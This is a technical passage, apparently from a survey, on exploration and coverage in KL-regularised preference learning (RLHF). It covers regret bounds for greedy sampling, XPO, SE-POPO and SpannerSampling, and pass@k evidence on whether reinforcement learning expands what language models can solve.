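The penalty also limits the loss from small estimation errors. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, and β = 1. If the learner overestimates one of them by 0.1, it shows that answer 52.5% of the time and loses about 0.00125 in J. Halving the error divides the loss by four. After t rounds, the squared error is typically of order 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows like log T. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which is of order 1/√t, so the total can grow like √T.

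Zhao and colleagues prove such a bound for numerical rewards, using an algorithm that adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimates. For utilities between 0 and 1, the regret is of order (E/β) log T log N, where E is the eluder dimension.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves logarithmic regret for learning from preferences without deliberate exploration. In each round, the learner estimates the utilities from all duels so far and solves the penalised objective for that estimate. It then draws one answer from this solution and the other from the starting model. This works because no possible target gives an answer more than e^(1/β) times its probability under the starting model. Samples from the starting model therefore cover every target to some extent, but the factor e^(1/β) also appears in the regret bound.

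The bound of Wu and colleagues still contains the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it. For numerical rewards, their bound is of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

where δ is the failure probability, and they extend the result to preferences. This bound applies to the hidden-option case with 10^470 answers, even though its eluder dimension is about 10^470.

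The formula's guarantee is less impressive with numbers put in. With β = 1, a million rounds and δ = 1%, it gives about 112,000 before constants. A learner that never leaves the starting model loses at most 1/(8β) per round, or 125,000 in total. With β = 0.1, the formula exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T is about 2 × 10^14. Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than deliberate exploration when the penalty is strong, and a worse one when it is weak.

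The penalty doesn't remove the need for sharing either. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves lower bounds for K unrelated options with numerical rewards. Regret is at least of order (K/β) log(β²T/K) if the penalty is strong enough, and at least of order √(KT), up to logarithms, if it is weak. With 1,000 options, a million rounds and β = 0.1, the first formula gives 23,000, compared with 31,600 for √(KT). These results are consistent with the bound of Wang and colleagues, because log N grows in proportion to K when every option can have any utility. In the hidden-option case, log N grows only like log K.

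These results also don't bound the regret from the first section, which counts both options in a duel. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues always takes half of its answers from the starting model, so users keep seeing mediocre answers if that model is mediocre. Their regret counts only the model that produces the other half.

### Exploring beyond the starting model

Bounds with a factor of e^(1/β) are useless when β is small, which is when the target can favour answers that the starting model rarely gives. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that this factor reflects a real weakness of common methods. The paper studies online DPO, which repeatedly draws two answers from the current model, gets a label for which one is preferred and refits the model. In the paper's example, the model can stay at least 1/8 short of the target for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds,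 with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

The example has only two possible answers. Online DPO fails because the starting model almost never gives the good one, so the learner doesn't see it. A learner that deliberately compared the two would need far fewer duels.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) changes this procedure in two ways.

1. It draws one answer from the current model and the other from the starting model.
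2. When it refits the model, it adds a term that lowers the probability of the answers drawn from the starting model.

The added term favours utility functions under which some answers are much better than the starting model's. The model then moves towards answers that could be very good and that the duels so far haven't ruled out.

Xie and colleagues assume that the target is one of N candidate models. Up to logarithms, the best model from T rounds falls short of the target by at most order

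$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\log N}{T}}$$

where R is the range of the utilities and V limits how far the candidates' probabilities can differ from the starting model's. C is the coverability of the candidate models. It is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every answer at least 1/C of the probability that any candidate gives it. This distribution doesn't have to be the starting model, and the learner doesn't have to know it.

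When C is small, XPO can therefore find answers that the starting model hardly covers. If any of 10^470 unrelated answers could be the one the target is most likely to give, C is about 10^470 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Like V(α) in the previous section, C measures how well one sampling distribution can cover every possibility. XPO relies on an assumption about how the candidate models are related instead of on good coverage by the starting model.

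The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), so β can shrink as T grows. The target then approaches the best answer, and the guarantee extends to utility without the penalty.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They ran three iterations, and another model supplied the preferences. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the exploration term. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these scores by three to four points, so the differences could be due to chance.

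### Large differences in utility

The factor e^(2R) in the XPO bound comes from the logistic link. Suppose the starting model's answer has utility 0, a good answer has utility 8 and the best has utility 10. The good answer beats the starting model's with probability 0.9997, and the best beats it with probability 0.99995. Detecting this difference takes thousands of duels. In a direct duel, the best answer beats the good one with probability 0.88, so a few duels are usually enough to tell which is better.

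*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the opponent as the learner improves. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into about R stages. The opponent is the starting model in the first stage and the model produced by the previous stage in each later one. The learner can improve on even a poor opponent by a fixed amount, so after about R stages the opponent is good enough for precise comparisons.

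The main theorem assumes that winning probabilities are linear in d known features of each prompt and pair of answers. Getting within ε of the best answers then takes order dR⁷ log N/ε² duels, ignoring logarithms of other quantities. The factor corresponding to R⁷ for XPO is e^(4R), because the number of duels grows with the square of the error bound. For R = 10, R⁷ is ten million and e^(4R) is about 2 × 10^17.

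It also assumes that the best answers have a bounded KL divergence from the starting model. This condition is mild because it depends only on the logarithm of coverage. If the best answers start with a probability of 10^(−50), the divergence is about 115, and the proof multiplies it by a very small β. Exploration can therefore make up for very poor coverage, at least in terms of the number of duels.

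In experiments on a similar Llama model, SE-POPO scored 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after three iterations, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. On new prompts like those in training, its answers beat the starting model's 73.3% of the time, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. Chen and colleagues used a simplified exploration term because the full one requires generating new answers at every training step, which was too slow.

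They also tested the choice of opponent with DPO. After three iterations, a model trained on pairs of its own answers beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one answer in each pair came from the starting model. According to the text, the first method had a much larger lead in average reward, but the table shows the reverse, with −2.63 for the first and −0.02 for the second. The two numbers are probably swapped, since DPO has an average of −0.02 in the main results.

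*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this line of work with exploration that depends on the data already collected.

### Few comparisons, many samples

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that the number of answers the computer has to generate depends on good coverage. The number of answers that need feedback can be kept low without it.

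They measure coverage by the largest ratio π\*(y)/π₀(y), which is roughly the number of samples it takes to find a good answer by chance. In the earlier example, where good answers start with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 957. If good answers instead start with a probability of 10^(−50), the ratio is 22,000 at β = 0.1, where the target still gives them almost no probability. At β = 0.005, the target consists almost entirely of good answers, and the ratio is 10^50.

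The models are linear in d features, but the learner sees an answer's features only after generating it. The proof uses one hidden good answer that the starting model rarely gives. The learner can draw samples until that answer appears, or it can search through the possible weights until it finds a model that favours it. With many features, this search takes exponentially long. With β = 0.01 and a million features, the learner has to generate on the order of 5 × 10^21 answers, or as many as the coverage ratio if that is smaller. The learner can avoid this only by getting feedback on at least an eighth of all possible answers.

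Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps feedback to a minimum.

1. Generate many pairs of answers from the starting model, and ask for feedback only if a pair's features differ in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered.
2. Fit the weights to this feedback.
3. Generate more answers from the starting model and keep each with a probability that rises with its estimated utility. Ignore the estimate in directions where it is too uncertain.
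4. Get feedback on these answers, refit and repeat from step 3.

With ten features, utilities between 0 and 1, and both β and the permitted error set to 0.1, the bound on feedback is about 10,000 pieces, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on generated answers is about 10^10 times the coverage ratio, or about 10^13 for a ratio of 1,000. These results are for numerical scores, but Foster and colleagues explain that the algorithm extends to preferences.

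They also prove that, in their setting, a method that changes only the training objective, as XPO does, can't learn from few comparisons with a manageable amount of computation. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by doing extra computation each time it generates an answer.

The search is much easier under the stronger assumption that the learner can judge each token separately. Suppose the right token has probability 1/2 at each of 100 positions. The whole answer then has a probability of about 10^(−30), but such a learner would need only about two tries per position. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the case where known features determine the value of a partly written answer.

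Coverage matters even more if the learner can't generate new answers. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves lower bounds on the error when learning from a fixed set of numerical scores. Ignoring other factors, the unavoidable error under a strong KL penalty is proportional to the coverage ratio divided by the number of scores.

### Checking the assumptions in a real model

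Developers choose β and can calculate the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) for any answer they generate. But the theorems require a limit on this ratio for every possible answer, and that limit depends on the range of utilities. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, different models had average rewards between −6.8 and −2.0 on the same kind of prompt, so the range over individual answers is at least 4.7. At β = 0.1, that would allow probabilities to change by a factor of about 10^20, which makes any bound proportional to e^(R/β) too large to be useful.

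The assumption that the true utility is among the candidates is harder to check. As with slightly wrong features, a reward model can fit well on average and still have a large error on a rare kind of answer. If it scores such answers too high, training can make them common.

None of these papers directly measures coverability or eluder dimension for a full-sized language model. Foster and colleagues defend their linear model by arguing that it describes a network in which only the last layer changes. They cite some evidence that later training of deep networks behaves similarly.

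If a computer can check the answers, we can estimate coverage by sampling, but only down to a level set by the number of samples. If 1,024 independent answers to a prompt all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 0.3%. The true chance could be 1 in 10,000, in which case training might well find a correct answer, or it could be 10^(−50), in which case sampling would never find one.

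### What training runs show

Most of the evidence on coverage comes from training on mathematics and similar tasks, where a program checks the answers instead of anyone comparing them. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k roughly measures coverage.

One view is that such training mainly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the evidence. Trained models do better with few attempts, but the models they started from often catch up when both get many. The paper warns against treating success within k attempts (pass@k) as a perfect measure of what a model can reach.

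*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that training found essentially no new solvable problems. The drop is weak evidence for this. The two figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the difference may be a single problem.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a reason to expect such results. Without outside exploration, the model learns only from its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among them. Search or imitation of a stronger model can supply answers that the model being trained would not have generated.

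*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) presents the opposing view, that the limit comes from models' lack of explicit exploration. Its method generates answers as branching trees, adapts the search to the problem's difficulty, and rewards branches that differ in meaning.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) has evidence for both views. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the starting model rarely solved, a Qwen3 model trained on mathematics improved from 3.8% to 9.9% on pass@1 and from 34% to 51% on pass@1024.

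The BoxNet result shows that training can increase the range of problems a model solves within about a thousand attempts, but the starting model may already have had some chance of solving the additional problems. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 87%. This would look like a new ability, although the starting model could have found the same solutions with more attempts.

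Coverage can also improve during training, because each update changes the answers that the model generates next. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies this effect in preference learning. If training on easier prompts makes a useful step more likely on harder ones too, the model can start to find answers that were once too rare to sample. Its initial coverage therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on what it can learn, even if it samples only from itself.
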